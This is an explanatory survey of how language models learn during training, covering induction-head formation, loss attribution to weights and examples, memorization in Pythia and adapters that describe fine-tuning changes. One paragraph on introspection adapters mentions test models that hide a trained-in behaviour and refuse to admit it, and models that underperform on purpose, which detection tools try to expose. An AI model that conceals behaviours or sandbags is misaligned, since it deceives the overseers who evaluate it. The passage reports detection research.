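The Markov-chain task has no corpus statistics to learn. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) used a task that combines corpus statistics with statistics that change from sequence to sequence. Each sequence has 256 characters, from a vocabulary of 65, and mostly follows bigram probabilities taken from a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. But a few characters act as triggers, and within a sequence each trigger is always followed by the same randomly chosen character. In one sequence, b might follow every a and s might follow every t. In the next sequence, the successors are different. A model can therefore predict a trigger's successor only after the pair has appeared once in the sequence.

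In a preliminary experiment with fixed triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted these later successors with more than 99 per cent accuracy, compared with around 55 per cent for a one-layer model. When the triggers also changed between sequences, the two-layer model reached 95 per cent.

To follow how the circuit forms, Bietti and colleagues treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which returns a stored vector when multiplied by the vector paired with it. Suppose a matrix has to turn uₐ into v_b and uₜ into v_s. The sum of two outer products does this:

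W = v_b uₐᵀ + v_s uₜᵀ

Multiplying W by uₐ gives

W uₐ = v_b (uₐ · uₐ) + v_s (uₜ · uₐ)

If uₐ has length 1 and is perpendicular to uₜ, the result is exactly v_b. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. With 128 entries, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.09, so W returns v_b with a little of v_s mixed in. A matrix can hold many pairs this way, but each added pair increases this interference.

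Gradient descent produces such matrices without special design because its updates are themselves sums of outer products. Bietti and colleagues also show that averaging over many examples filters out irrelevant parts of the input. For example, if a token appears at random positions, the average keeps the token's vector while the position vectors largely cancel.

They simplified the transformer so that each part of the induction circuit would correspond to one matrix. They froze the embeddings, the position vectors, the vectors for output tokens and several attention matrices at random starting values, and replaced the query matrices with the identity. Four matrices remained to be learned:

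| Matrix | Pairs it should store |
|---|---|
| First-layer key matrix | Each position with the one before it |
| Second-layer key matrix | Each trigger with the record of that trigger as a previous token |
| Second-layer output matrix | Each attended token with the same token as the prediction |
| Feedforward matrix | Each token with its likely successors in the corpus |

For the first three matrices, a recall probe multiplies the matrix by one member of each pair and checks whether the result is closest to the other member. The score is the share of correct pairs. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one uses no trained classifier. For the feedforward matrix, the probe measures the KL divergence between the true corpus bigrams and the predictions from this matrix alone.

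### From the top layer down

When all four matrices trained together, the model learned the corpus bigrams first. Recall in the second-layer output matrix also improved early, but predictions of the triggers' successors improved only a little until the slower key matrices caught up.

In another experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the feedforward matrix, trained the model only on the predictable successors, and kept some matrices frozen for the first 300 steps. The key matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix could learn its pairs while attention was still spread almost evenly. After a trigger's first appearance, its successor is certain to be somewhere in the earlier text, whereas other tokens are no more common than usual. Averaged over many sequences, this difference is enough for the output matrix to learn to predict tokens that have already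 occurred. The second-layer key matrix could then learn where to attend, and it learned this more easily before the first-layer key matrix had learned than afterward.

Training therefore builds the circuit from the output back towards the input. A theorem for a simplified setting shows that three gradient steps can build it: first on the output matrix, then on the second-layer keys, then on the first-layer keys. The proof updates one matrix at a time and assumes unlimited data, so it shows that this order works but not that ordinary training must follow it.

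Early in this process, the model's attention adds up the preceding tokens without regard to order, which resembles the unigram stage in the Markov-chain task. The two experiments look different mainly because only one has corpus bigrams, which the feedforward matrix can learn without attention.

The frozen weights make the memories easy to identify but prevent the model from learning its own embeddings. The recall probes can only test for pairs the researchers chose in advance. Later in training, the feedforward and output matrices moved away from their expected contents, apparently because the feedforward matrix had begun to use information from the induction head. A falling recall score can therefore mean that the computation is now divided differently among the model's parts.

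### How waiting time depends on context length

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) confirmed the top-down order in a different task. Each sequence lists N items, each followed by its label, then repeats one item, and the model has to supply that item's label. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data meet certain symmetry assumptions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model. In experiments, only three of these mattered, one each for the output layer, the second attention layer and the first. When they trained only those three, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

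If only the output weight, the second-layer weight and the first-layer weight can change, they always grow in that order. The time the whole circuit takes to form grows with N², where N is the number of pairs in the list, so doubling the number of pairs in a long list makes it take about four times as long.

The square arises because the gradient for the second-layer weight contains two factors of roughly 1/N. Before attention has learned anything, the second layer returns an average of the whole list, in which the correct label has a share of roughly 1/N. The first layer also spreads its attention evenly, which weakens the link between a label and its item by another factor of about 1/N.

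In this account, the model must first learn to copy earlier tokens to the output. This is compatible with the delay Edelman and colleagues found, because data on which uniform attention does well can still slow the next step. The proof of the N² rule assumes squared-error loss, perpendicular input vectors and a query that always refers to the last pair, so the rule may not hold exactly in ordinary training.

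### What can shorten the plateau

The training data can greatly affect how soon a model learns the in-context pattern. The models of Bietti and colleagues learned it sooner when the unigram signal was removed or when there were more triggers or more common ones, and more slowly when the triggers changed between sequences. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) cites an experiment on a model with 3 million parameters in which giving some tokens more weight in the loss could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

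However, a sudden drop can occur without a sudden change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, although the heads formed abruptly. Samples from before or after the transition worked about as well as those from within it. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in a 100-step window around the transition.

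Changes to the architecture can remove the need for two layers. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, let each head mix the key at a position with the key from the position before, and do the same with values:

new keyᵢ = α₁ keyᵢ + α₂ keyᵢ₋₁

new valueᵢ = β₁ valueᵢ + β₂ valueᵢ₋₁

With α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, position 3 in cadba has a key for a and a value for d. One layer can then do the work of both heads. In a test on random sequences with repeated patterns, a one-layer model of this kind learned much faster than a standard two-layer model. Giving the standard model four layers did not help.

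Initialization also matters here. The mixing weights start at random values, so in a model with many heads, some heads start close to the right combination. Xu and colleagues argue that such a model does not have to learn corpus bigrams before induction. Their test sequences contained no corpus bigrams, so the experiment does not settle whether this is true. In standard transformers, starting the heads with different attention patterns can also prevent learning in stages, as noted earlier.

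None of these experiments shows how models behave when training data are limited. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of data and did not test their models on a different distribution of chains. A model trained repeatedly on the same few chains could store their probabilities in its weights instead of learning to count. It is also unclear whether a shorter plateau leads to a better model. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), models whose induction heads appeared earlier did not consistently end with a lower loss on held-out text.

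## Experiments that record the weight updates themselves

If a model's loss falls by 0.04 nats in one training step, a researcher who recorded the weight update can ask which weights produced the fall and which training examples changed those weights.

### Each weight's share of a change in loss

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the change in loss among the weights. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies the gradient for each weight by the change in that weight:

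share of weight i = gradient for i × change in i

If a model has two weights with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, and an update changes them by −0.1 and −0.05, their shares of the change in loss are 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 and (−0.2) × (−0.05) = +0.01. The first weight's change lowers the loss and the second's raises it, for a net decrease of 0.04.

With small steps of plain gradient descent on the full dataset, no weight's change would increase the loss. Each weight would change by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate, so its share of the change in loss would be −η times the gradient squared, which is never positive. But Lan and colleagues measure the gradient over the whole training set, and each update follows a small batch. A weight can move in a direction that raises the loss because the batch was unrepresentative, because the step was too large, or because of momentum, the part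 of an update that comes from earlier gradients.

The simple product is accurate only for small steps. Suppose the loss is w²/2 and a step takes w from 1 to −1. The loss ends where it began, but the gradient at the start is 1, so the product gives a fall of 2. Lan and colleagues correct for this by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step in the ratio 1:4:1. Here those gradients are 1, 0 and −1, so the average is zero, which gives the correct change in loss. The researchers divided the steps further until the error in each was below 0.001 and the total error was below 1 per cent.

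They applied the method to small image classifiers, not language models. In an average step, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights that affected the loss helped to lower it, depending on the network and the optimizer. The weights that helped varied from step to step, with a typical weight helping in about half of the steps and hurting in the rest. The loss falls because the helpful changes lower it slightly more than the harmful ones raise it.

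In one network, updates to the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training in all ten runs. When Lan and colleagues froze the first layer at its random starting weights, it no longer raised the loss, but the network did no better because neighbouring layers reduced the loss by less. Freezing the last layer did improve the result. So knowing that a layer raised the loss does not tell us whether freezing it would help.

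The method is slow because it needs the gradient over the full training set at every step. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the full set with one extra random batch per step and averaged the results over 15 steps. With this change, the method only doubled a translation transformer's training time. On a sample of 10,000 sentences, where they could also do the full calculation, the two versions ranked the parts of the model in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.905).

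Among the word embeddings, those of frequent words accounted for most of the fall in loss. The first update in the three-token language shows why one might expect this. Under gradient descent, row c has a quarter of row b's gradient and moves a quarter as far, so it contributes a sixteenth as much to the fall in loss. With Adam, it contributes a quarter as much at the first step.

### Tracing large weight changes to the text behind them

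To connect changes in the weights with particular pieces of text, researchers have to record what each training example contributes to an update. In 2023, one group did this for a three-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. They first compared each update with the text of its whole batch of 20 passages and found no discernible relationship. They then calculated each passage's contribution separately, which was simple because they used plain gradient descent, where earlier gradients don't carry over into the update.

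The run produced 292,000 sets of weight changes, one for each time the model saw a passage, and they took up 882 gigabytes. This record excludes the embeddings and the output matrix, which were too large to store. The researchers estimated that the same record for a model with 175 billion weights, trained on 700 billion tokens, would take up 490 exabytes, more than 500 million times as much.

They searched the record in four steps:

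1. At each training step, they kept only the 1,000 largest changes, about 0.13 per cent of the weights.
2. For each weight, they collected the passages that had caused its large changes.
3. They looked for words that were unusually common in those passages. Ranking words by count returned "the" and "of", and ranking them by relative frequency returned words that had occurred three or four times. The researchers therefore considered only words with at least 20 occurrences, took the 100 most overrepresented, and chose the most frequent of those. For one weight, the results included "finals", "scoring" and "federer".
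4. They grouped the weights by neuron (one of the numbers inside the feedforward part, together with its weights) and ablated each neuron by setting its weights to zero.

The clearest success was a neuron in the last layer whose weights had shifted sharply on passages containing "war". The researchers examined 232 positions where the model's top prediction was "war" either before or after they ablated the neuron, and ablation changed the prediction at 56 per cent of them. In their examples, the model predicted "war" only after ablation, so the neuron had apparently been suppressing the word. This was not evident from its activations, since it was not among the ten most or least active neurons in its layer on "war".

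Ablating the neuron also changed more than half of the relevant predictions for "film", "song" and "road", so its effect was not specific to one word. Ablating a second neuron, linked to sports, had a weaker effect, changing only 14 per cent of the predictions of "season".

The method failed in the early layers. Ablating one first-layer neuron changed the predictions of 330 words, but the search had flagged only eight of them. The researchers linked 23 neurons, about 2 per cent of the feedforward neurons, to particular words, and all 23 were in the last layer. They could not connect any of the changes in attention heads to the text. A neuron near the output can affect a word's logit directly, whereas an earlier one acts through the layers above it, and simple word counts may not capture what it does.

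### What one run and one neuron can establish

The ablation is good evidence that the finished model uses the neuron when it predicts "war", but much weaker evidence that the recorded passages gave the neuron this role. Testing that would require retraining the model without those passages. Judging whether 56 per cent is a lot would also require knowing how often ablating a randomly chosen neuron changes the same predictions.

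A single run can't show which findings would recur with another seed. The neurons within a layer are interchangeable, so swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In another run, a different neuron might handle the word "war", or several might share it.

Treating neurons or single weights as the units of learning is also a problem, because the loss change assigned to each unit depends on the directions used to describe the update. In the two-weight example, the same update can be described using the sum and the difference of the weights, each scaled to unit length. The shares are then −0.0225 and −0.0175. They still add up to −0.04, but both directions lowered the loss, whereas one of the two weights raised it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) extends Loss Change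 Allocation by allocating the loss change on individual examples to any chosen set of perpendicular directions.

Research on trained language models gives some reason to prefer such directions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) split the weights of a trained four-layer model into simple pieces, chosen so that each prediction needs only a few of them. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads. If training builds such a piece through small changes to many weights, a search for the 1,000 largest changes will miss it.

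### Reading a gradient as words

A gradient matrix is simpler than its number of entries suggests. As with the output matrix, each token's contribution to the gradient is an outer product, here of the matrix's input vector x and the error vector δ that backpropagation supplies for its output. If x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 3 | −1 |
| x₂ = 2 | 6 | −2 |

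The bottom row is twice the top row, so the matrix has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. A passage of n tokens gives a sum of n such matrices, which has rank at most n. For a 1,000 by 4,000 matrix and a ten-token passage, ten pairs of vectors (50,000 numbers) describe all four million entries.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, proved this bound and checked it on GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 100 short prompts. For the feedforward matrices, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 per cent of the time. The exception was the last layer, where the rank was always 1 because only the final token's prediction counted towards the loss.

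They then translated the vectors into words with the logit lens. This method multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to score every token, and the tokens with the highest or lowest scores serve as the translation. At the top of the model, the error vector is a sum of output embeddings weighted by p − y. For the half-trained model that gave b a probability of 0.7, the vector is 0.1 times the embedding of a, minus 0.3 times that of b, plus 0.2 times that of c. The correct token has the only negative weight, so it tends to get the lowest score. Gradient descent subtracts the vector, which adds the correct token's embedding.

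Residual connections carry this error vector back to the earlier layers. When Katz and colleagues calculated the update that would make GPT-2 complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the error vectors in most layers decoded to "Paris" or a related word, such as "Macron".

Training changes the two feedforward matrices in different ways, which Katz and colleagues call "imprint and shift". The update to the first matrix adds copies of the current input to the neurons' weights or subtracts them, which changes how strongly the neurons respond to similar inputs. The update to the second matrix shifts the neurons' contributions to the output towards the target token.

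To test this account, they skipped backpropagation and wrote the target's embedding directly into one second-layer matrix, paired with the input at the last token. In 1,000 trials, this was about as good as leading editing methods at making the model produce the new answer, but worse than the best of them at applying the answer to paraphrases and leaving other facts unchanged. The result supports the "shift" half of the account, at least for a single deliberate change to a trained model.

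In ordinary training, every token counts towards the loss. When a batch contains millions of tokens, the bound on the rank exceeds the size of the matrix, so it doesn't limit the rank. Adam also changes the rank because it rescales each entry separately. Katz and colleagues instead used plain gradient descent on one prompt at a time and left out attention. Like the researchers who recorded every update, they found the early layers hard to interpret.

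### Splitting a prediction among training examples

Loss Change Allocation divides a change in loss among weights but not among training examples. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides the change in a model's output among both. It expresses a trained model's output for some input as its output before training plus one term for every combination of training step, weight and example. Each term is the product of how strongly the output responds to the weight during that step and how far the example moved the weight. A separate set of terms covers weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

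Their formula applies to AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is used to train many language models. Because of momentum, a training example keeps moving the weights for several steps after the one in which it was used. The formula counts these later movements as part of that example's effect.

The terms add up exactly if one averages the response over the whole path from the old weights to the new ones, but a computer can only sample the path at a finite number of points. For a small transformer trained on modular addition, ten points per step reproduced 75 per cent of the model's answers, and 100 points reproduced all of them. With 100 points, the method also matched every decision of two image classifiers.

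The formula gives an exact breakdown by example of the training run that took place, but it does not predict what would have happened without one of those examples. Adam's rescaling depends on all recent examples, so removing one would change how far the others move the weights, as well as every gradient after that point.

A complete set of terms is also very large. Microgpt has 4,192 weights and 27 possible outputs, so 1,000 steps and 1,000 examples would give 113 billion terms for each prediction. Eichin and colleagues therefore add up the terms they don't need to separate, such as those for all the weights in a layer. They applied the method to a subset of checkpoints from EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Feedforward parts in the outer layers dominated the early learning, and attention in the middle layers gained influence later.

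They tested the scores for individual weights on an image classifier by keeping only the highest-scoring weights and setting the rest to zero. With 70 to 99 per cent of the weights removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains the network along the way, and its predictions were closer to the original classifier's. The highest-scoring weights therefore matter to the finished network.

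### How Pythia memorizes text

Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used ExPLAIND to study how this ability develops in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. The paper counts a passage as memorized if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32.

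For a single training step, the change in the loss on a passage splits exactly into three kinds of contribution: one from each example in the batch, one from momentum and one from weight decay. Each contribution is itself a product:

contribution = −(sensitivity × magnitude × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, averaged over the step, and measures how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the weights. Magnitude is the length of the relevant part of the update. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the passage's gradient and the vector that the update subtracts from the weights. The passage's loss falls when alignment is positive and rises when it is negative. In the two-weight example, the sensitivity is 0.539, the magnitude 0.112 and the alignment 0.664, which again gives a loss change of −0.04.

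Eichin and colleagues compared four groups of 32 passages. Two groups were memorized, and two control groups were not. In each pair, one group contained passages that occur more than five times in the training data and the other contained rarer ones. For the model with one billion weights, the typical values through most of training were:

| Passages | Alignment with the update from the passage itself | Alignment with updates from other text |
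|---|---|---|
| Memorized, frequent ("recited") | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Memorized, rare ("recollected") | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Controls, frequent and rare | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Memorized passages thus gain more from their own updates. Eichin and colleagues infer that other training text keeps overwriting the recited passages, which stay memorized because the model sees them repeatedly. Other text interferes little with the recollected passages, so the model can memorize them from a few occurrences.

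The loss on recited passages had diverged from the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages had done so by about step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. At step 10,000, a simple classifier could tell memorized passages from controls with 84.4 per cent accuracy using their loss, 75.0 per cent using the ExPLAIND measures, and 90.6 per cent using both. The measures therefore add information to the loss, although they predict less well on their own. There were only 128 passages, so each percentage point corresponds to little more than one passage.

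These results all come from simulated updates. Pythia's developers released checkpoints but not the running averages that Adam kept during training. At each checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues put the chosen passages into a batch of text from near the end of the training data and calculated the update that batch would cause. They estimated Adam's rescaling from other samples and left out momentum, which, with the usual settings, accounts for about nine tenths of the averaged gradient behind each step.

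An error in the estimate of Adam's rescaling could also distort the comparison between memorized and control passages. Under plain gradient descent with a small step, every passage would have an alignment close to 1 with its own update, because the update would be a multiple of the passage's gradient. The values in the table are much lower, largely because Adam's rescaling turns the update away from the gradient. The estimate is at least reasonable, though, since the simulated updates consistently lowered the loss on all the groups.

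Ablation independently supports part of the account. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights by how much they had helped the memorized passages, then set a very small fraction of them to zero in the finished model. Zeroing weights chosen from the updates at step 2,000 already removed nearly all verbatim recall. The loss on the control passages rose by less than 0.1 when the fraction was small.

The ranking worked only after they excluded the input embeddings. These had the highest scores, but removing them damaged the model's general predictions as much as its recall, so a large contribution to the loss during training does not prove that a weight stores the memory. In models with up to a billion weights, switching off a single attention head could also abolish recall. One head is unlikely to hold all these passages, so it may be part of a general mechanism for continuing text verbatim.

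### Asking a model what fine-tuning changed

Some researchers have tried to get descriptions of weight changes in plain words rather than numbers. They study fine-tuning, in which a trained model is trained further on a narrower dataset, and examine the total difference between the weights before and after, which doesn't show the individual updates. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes this difference as τ and frames the task as answering questions about it.

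In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a language model, each to bring up a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret code. They used 4,660 copies to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a fine-tuned copy name its topic when asked. On the remaining 100 copies, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for one model with four billion weights and 4.82 for another.

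The adapter had not learned to read weight changes in general. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise the news event that a copy had learned about, and it also did well on its own task. When the two adapters swapped tasks, neither scored above 1.25, close to the score without any adapter. Other adapters, trained to report the secret code instead of the topic, got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models.

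In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) achieved broader results with larger models and more varied behaviours. They also added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on 56 models that had a hidden behaviour and were trained not to admit it. An automated investigator with the adapter and ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. False alarms remained common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of its answers about two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8 per cent of answers about similar models that did not.

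It is unclear whether these adapters read the weights at all. A fine-tuned model behaves differently, and the adapter may detect that behaviour through the model's activations, a possibility Goel and colleagues leave open. The weight difference alone cannot explain all of the reports, because Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter also reported behaviours the base model had before fine-tuning, although less often (8 to 10 per cent of the time, against 22 to 26 per cent for newly added ones).

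Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, argue that earlier systems for reading weight updates readily make up descriptions for updates that contain no information. They trained a separate copy of a 14-billion-weight model to describe updates temporarily added to its own weights, and to reply that it found nothing when an update was empty or random noise. When the model made 100 attempts to describe each new update, at least one was correct for 2 per cent of the updates that taught a fact and 16 per cent of those that taught a behaviour.

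These figures are not directly comparable with those of Goel and colleagues, whose question already implied that there was a topic to name. But they suggest that much of the earlier success depended on narrow tasks. The updates did contain some readable information, since the correct description's log-probability was about 0.13 nats per token higher with the matching update in place than with another of the same type.

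### Cost, exactness and causal support

| Method | Cost | Exactness | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss Change Allocation | Full-dataset gradients at every step, or twice the normal training time with sampling | Shares sum to the loss change within a small error | Freezing layers gave results the shares did not predict |
| Recording every example's update | 882 gigabytes for a very small model | Exact record, but a rough search for words | Ablation supports some last-layer neurons |
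| Backward Lens | One backward pass per prompt | Exact split of a gradient, approximate translation into words | Hand-written updates produced the target answer |
| ExPLAIND with the full training record | Up to 100 gradients per step, and very large tables | Matches the trained model with enough sampling points | Pruning supports the scores in an image classifier |
| ExPLAIND at Pythia checkpoints | Moderate, since it needs only checkpoints | Approximate, without momentum | Ablation removes recall, but not when applied to the embeddings |
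| Descriptions in words | Thousands of fine-tuned models for some readers | No guarantee; false reports are common | Success on models with known behaviours |

Most of the causal tests in the table alter a finished model. They can show that a weight matters to its predictions, but not that a particular training example caused the behaviour. Testing that requires changing the training and running it again, which is easy for toy models but takes a lot of compute for large ones. A researcher could record every update of microgpt, retrain it without a chosen name, and compare the result with what the recorded updates had suggested.

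## What early outputs show about the stages of learning

A program can generate text from any checkpoint of a language model by supplying a prompt, then repeatedly drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. These samples are easy to read and are often the first evidence people see that a model learns in stages. But a sample contains only the tokens that happened to be drawn, so stricter tests measure the probabilities directly.

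### From noise to names

In 2015 Karpathy, who later wrote microgpt, trained a recurrent network on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, one character at a time, and generated a sample every 100 iterations.

| Iteration | Excerpt | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | "astai f ogoh eoase rrranbyne" | Strings of letters with spaces between them |
| 300 | "Keushey. Thom here" | Full stops and quotation marks |
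| 500 | "we counter. He stutn co des." | Short, common words |
| 700 | "the hall for Prince Velzonski's" | Longer stretches that resemble English |
| 1,200 | "he repeated by her door" | Longer words, exclamation marks |
| 2,000 | "replied Natasha" | Names from the novel |

Karpathy concluded that the network first learned to separate words with spaces, then learned short words, then longer ones, and much later themes spanning several words.

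Karpathy's first sample doesn't support the first step, because character frequencies alone can explain it. The sample, reprinted in *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it* (Thomas, 2026), has about 150 characters, 26 of them spaces. A model that knew only how common each character is would also produce word-like strings, because a space would turn up every six characters or so. Another space would follow about one in six of its spaces, and a space would follow about one in six of its commas. In Karpathy's sample, a space follows four of the 26 spaces and one of the five commas, which is close to that rate.

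The last sample is better evidence, because a model that used only one preceding letter would almost never spell "Natasha". The network must have been using several. The sample can't show whether the network had learned anything about Natasha beyond the spelling.

Bhatia (2023) repeated the exercise with a small transformer he calls BabyGPT in *Watch an A.I. Learn to Write by Reading Nothing but ‘Jane Austen’*, an interactive article for The New York Times. He trained it on Austen's complete works, also one character at a time, for under an hour on a laptop. All the samples continue a line of dialogue that ends with "said Elizabeth".

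Before training, digits and capitals appeared about as often as ordinary letters, as expected from uniform guessing. After 250 rounds, most of the words were still invented, but "the" appeared as a separate word four times in about 450 characters. Based on rough English letter statistics, drawing each character independently would produce a separate "the" about once in 90,000 characters, and using a table of letter bigrams would produce one about once in 750. The model was therefore using at least one preceding letter and probably more. The sample also contains many stray letters, such as "t" and "m", which are typical of text generated from bigrams.

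Short words such as "this" and "she" were common in the model's output by round 500, and most of its words were real by round 5,000. At round 30,000 it produced "they will ever be a lively young woman", which is nearly grammatical but makes little sense. Bhatia says the generated sentences rarely occur in Austen's text, so the model was not simply copying it, though it may have copied shorter phrases.

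The samples from rounds 250 and 500 share the odd fragment "riteand the uth", and the last two both begin with "rather repeated". Bhatia's program presumably used the same random numbers each time, which makes the comparison fairer because more of the difference between samples comes from the model. The program saved the model only when its score on held-out text improved, so the round numbers are less certain, and the final sample may come from an earlier round.

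Bhatia also gives an example that does not depend on random draws. After "stai", BabyGPT predicts n, r or perhaps d, but after "downstai" it strongly favours r. Both contexts end in the same four letters, so a model that used only those letters would make the same prediction in both cases. BabyGPT must therefore also use earlier letters.

### A model that starts with whole words

Models whose tokens are words and pieces of words skip the spelling stages. Thomas trained a transformer with 163 million weights on about 3.2 billion tokens of web text, saved 57 checkpoints, and had each one continue the words "Every effort moves you". Before any training, the output already included "Zimmerman" and "capitalists", because the vocabulary contains them as tokens or as pieces that combine easily.

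At step 617 the model produced "and to was, in the, a, The", which suggests it had learned which tokens are common but little about their order. By step 1,234 it wrote "take the rest of the mainstay in all of his team", and by step 2,468 it could begin a sensible sentence. Thomas judged the text fairly coherent about a third of the way through training.

Each published sample is a single draw of 20 tokens, and Thomas chose the checkpoints he found interesting. The samples are enough to show that the model at step 617 differs greatly from the one at step 9,255, but not to show when it learned a particular skill. At step 25,297 the model wrote of "a complex issue of complexity and complexity", while at step 28,382 it produced a fluent sentence. With only one draw from each, the difference could be due to chance as easily as to learning. Twenty tokens are also too few to show whether the model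 stays on topic for a paragraph.

The prompt also affects the output. Many of the later samples read like motivational or business writing, which Thomas attributes partly to the web pages in the training data and partly to his prompt. A prompt about cooking might have made the same checkpoints look better or worse.

### What temperature does to a sample

Most programs that generate text have a setting called temperature, and divide every logit by it before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. In the notes to an online demonstration, Karpathy warns that a lower setting yields "more of the same common words".

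Suppose a model of the three-token language has learned only the frequencies, 0.5 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.1 for c. At a temperature of 0.3, it generates a 68 per cent of the time, b 32 per cent and c only 0.3 per cent. Someone who saw only the samples might conclude that the model had not learned c.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) sampled text from five training runs of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The runs differed in their initial weights and in the order of the data. Checkpoints from each run continued 100 randomly chosen pieces of text at a temperature of 0.3. After 100 training steps, 99.8 per cent of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. A token that is ten times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 becomes about 2,150 times as likely at 0.3, so a model that had learned the token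 frequencies would produce little besides these three tokens. Thomas used a temperature of 1, and the mixture of common words in his sample at step 617 may reflect much the same state of learning.

After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 the models mostly wrote coherent sentences, but 10.8 per cent of the continuations used the same three-word phrase at least three times. This share fell to 6.0 per cent at step 100,000 and 4.7 per cent at step 1,000,000. The low temperature probably raises all these figures, but it was the same at every checkpoint, so the decline is still informative. Counting a feature over many prompts and several runs is much more reliable than picking out examples.

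### Known values for the loss

The loss on held-out text is computed from the probability the model assigns to each token, and it doesn't depend on random sampling. It can be compared with the losses of simpler predictors on the same text. The Shakespeare excerpt in the course chapter *Character-Level Language Modeling* has about 65 different characters, so uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 65, or about 4.17 nats per character. An untrained model with a much higher loss is assigning high probability to wrong characters, often because its initial weights are too large.

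In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) provide a fuller set of reference values for *War and Peace* by measuring the loss of n-gram models that use a fixed number of preceding characters. Their version of the text contains 87 different characters.

| Predictor | Loss per character (nats) |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 4.466 |
| 1 preceding character | 2.399 |
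| 2 preceding characters | 1.928 |
| 3 preceding characters | 1.521 |
| 4 preceding characters | 1.314 |
| 6 preceding characters | 1.203 |
| 20 preceding characters | 1.195 |
| Best recurrent network | 1.077 |

A network that reaches a loss of 2.1 on this text must be using more than one preceding character, because no model limited to one could do noticeably better than 2.399. However, a network with a loss of 2.5 may also be using longer contexts, but using them badly.

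The inference also gets weaker as the contexts get longer. The book's 3.3 million characters are enough to estimate what follows each single character, but far too few for most strings of 20. The n-gram loss stops improving at about seven characters because longer strings occur too rarely to give reliable counts, so the plateau doesn't show that earlier text is useless. A network with a loss below 1.195 may generalise better from the same few characters, and Karpathy and colleagues call their result only weak evidence that the network uses text more than 20 characters back.

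Better evidence comes from a second dataset, the source code of the Linux operating system. Every opening brace needs a closing one, often much later. When the opening brace was more than 20 characters back, the n-gram model couldn't use it to predict the closing one. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a separate memory, gave the closing brace a higher probability than the n-gram model did, and the gains were clearest at distances of up to about 60 characters.

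Reference values from one text don't apply to another. The loss from predicting each character using only the one before it is 2.702 on the Linux code but 2.399 on the novel. The choice of tokens makes an even larger difference. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token, or about 2.7 nats per character on Thomas's text, which has about four characters per token. Uniform guessing over 65 characters gives a much higher loss of 4.17 nats per character. The subword loss is lower even before the model has learned anything because the vocabulary already reflects which strings are common.

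### Which n-gram model the predictions resemble

Comparing a model's predictions with those of simpler predictors is a more direct test than measuring its loss. Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM, during its first three passes through the data, with small networks that took only a fixed number of characters as input. They measured the difference in predictions with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the same result whichever predictor comes first. The LSTM was closest to the one-character network in the first few iterations, and then to the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn.

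Chang and colleagues found a similar order with subword tokens. They recorded each model's surprisal, the loss on a single token in bits, for one million tokens of held-out text. They correlated these values with the surprisals of n-gram models. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, at around step 1,000, and then for bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams.

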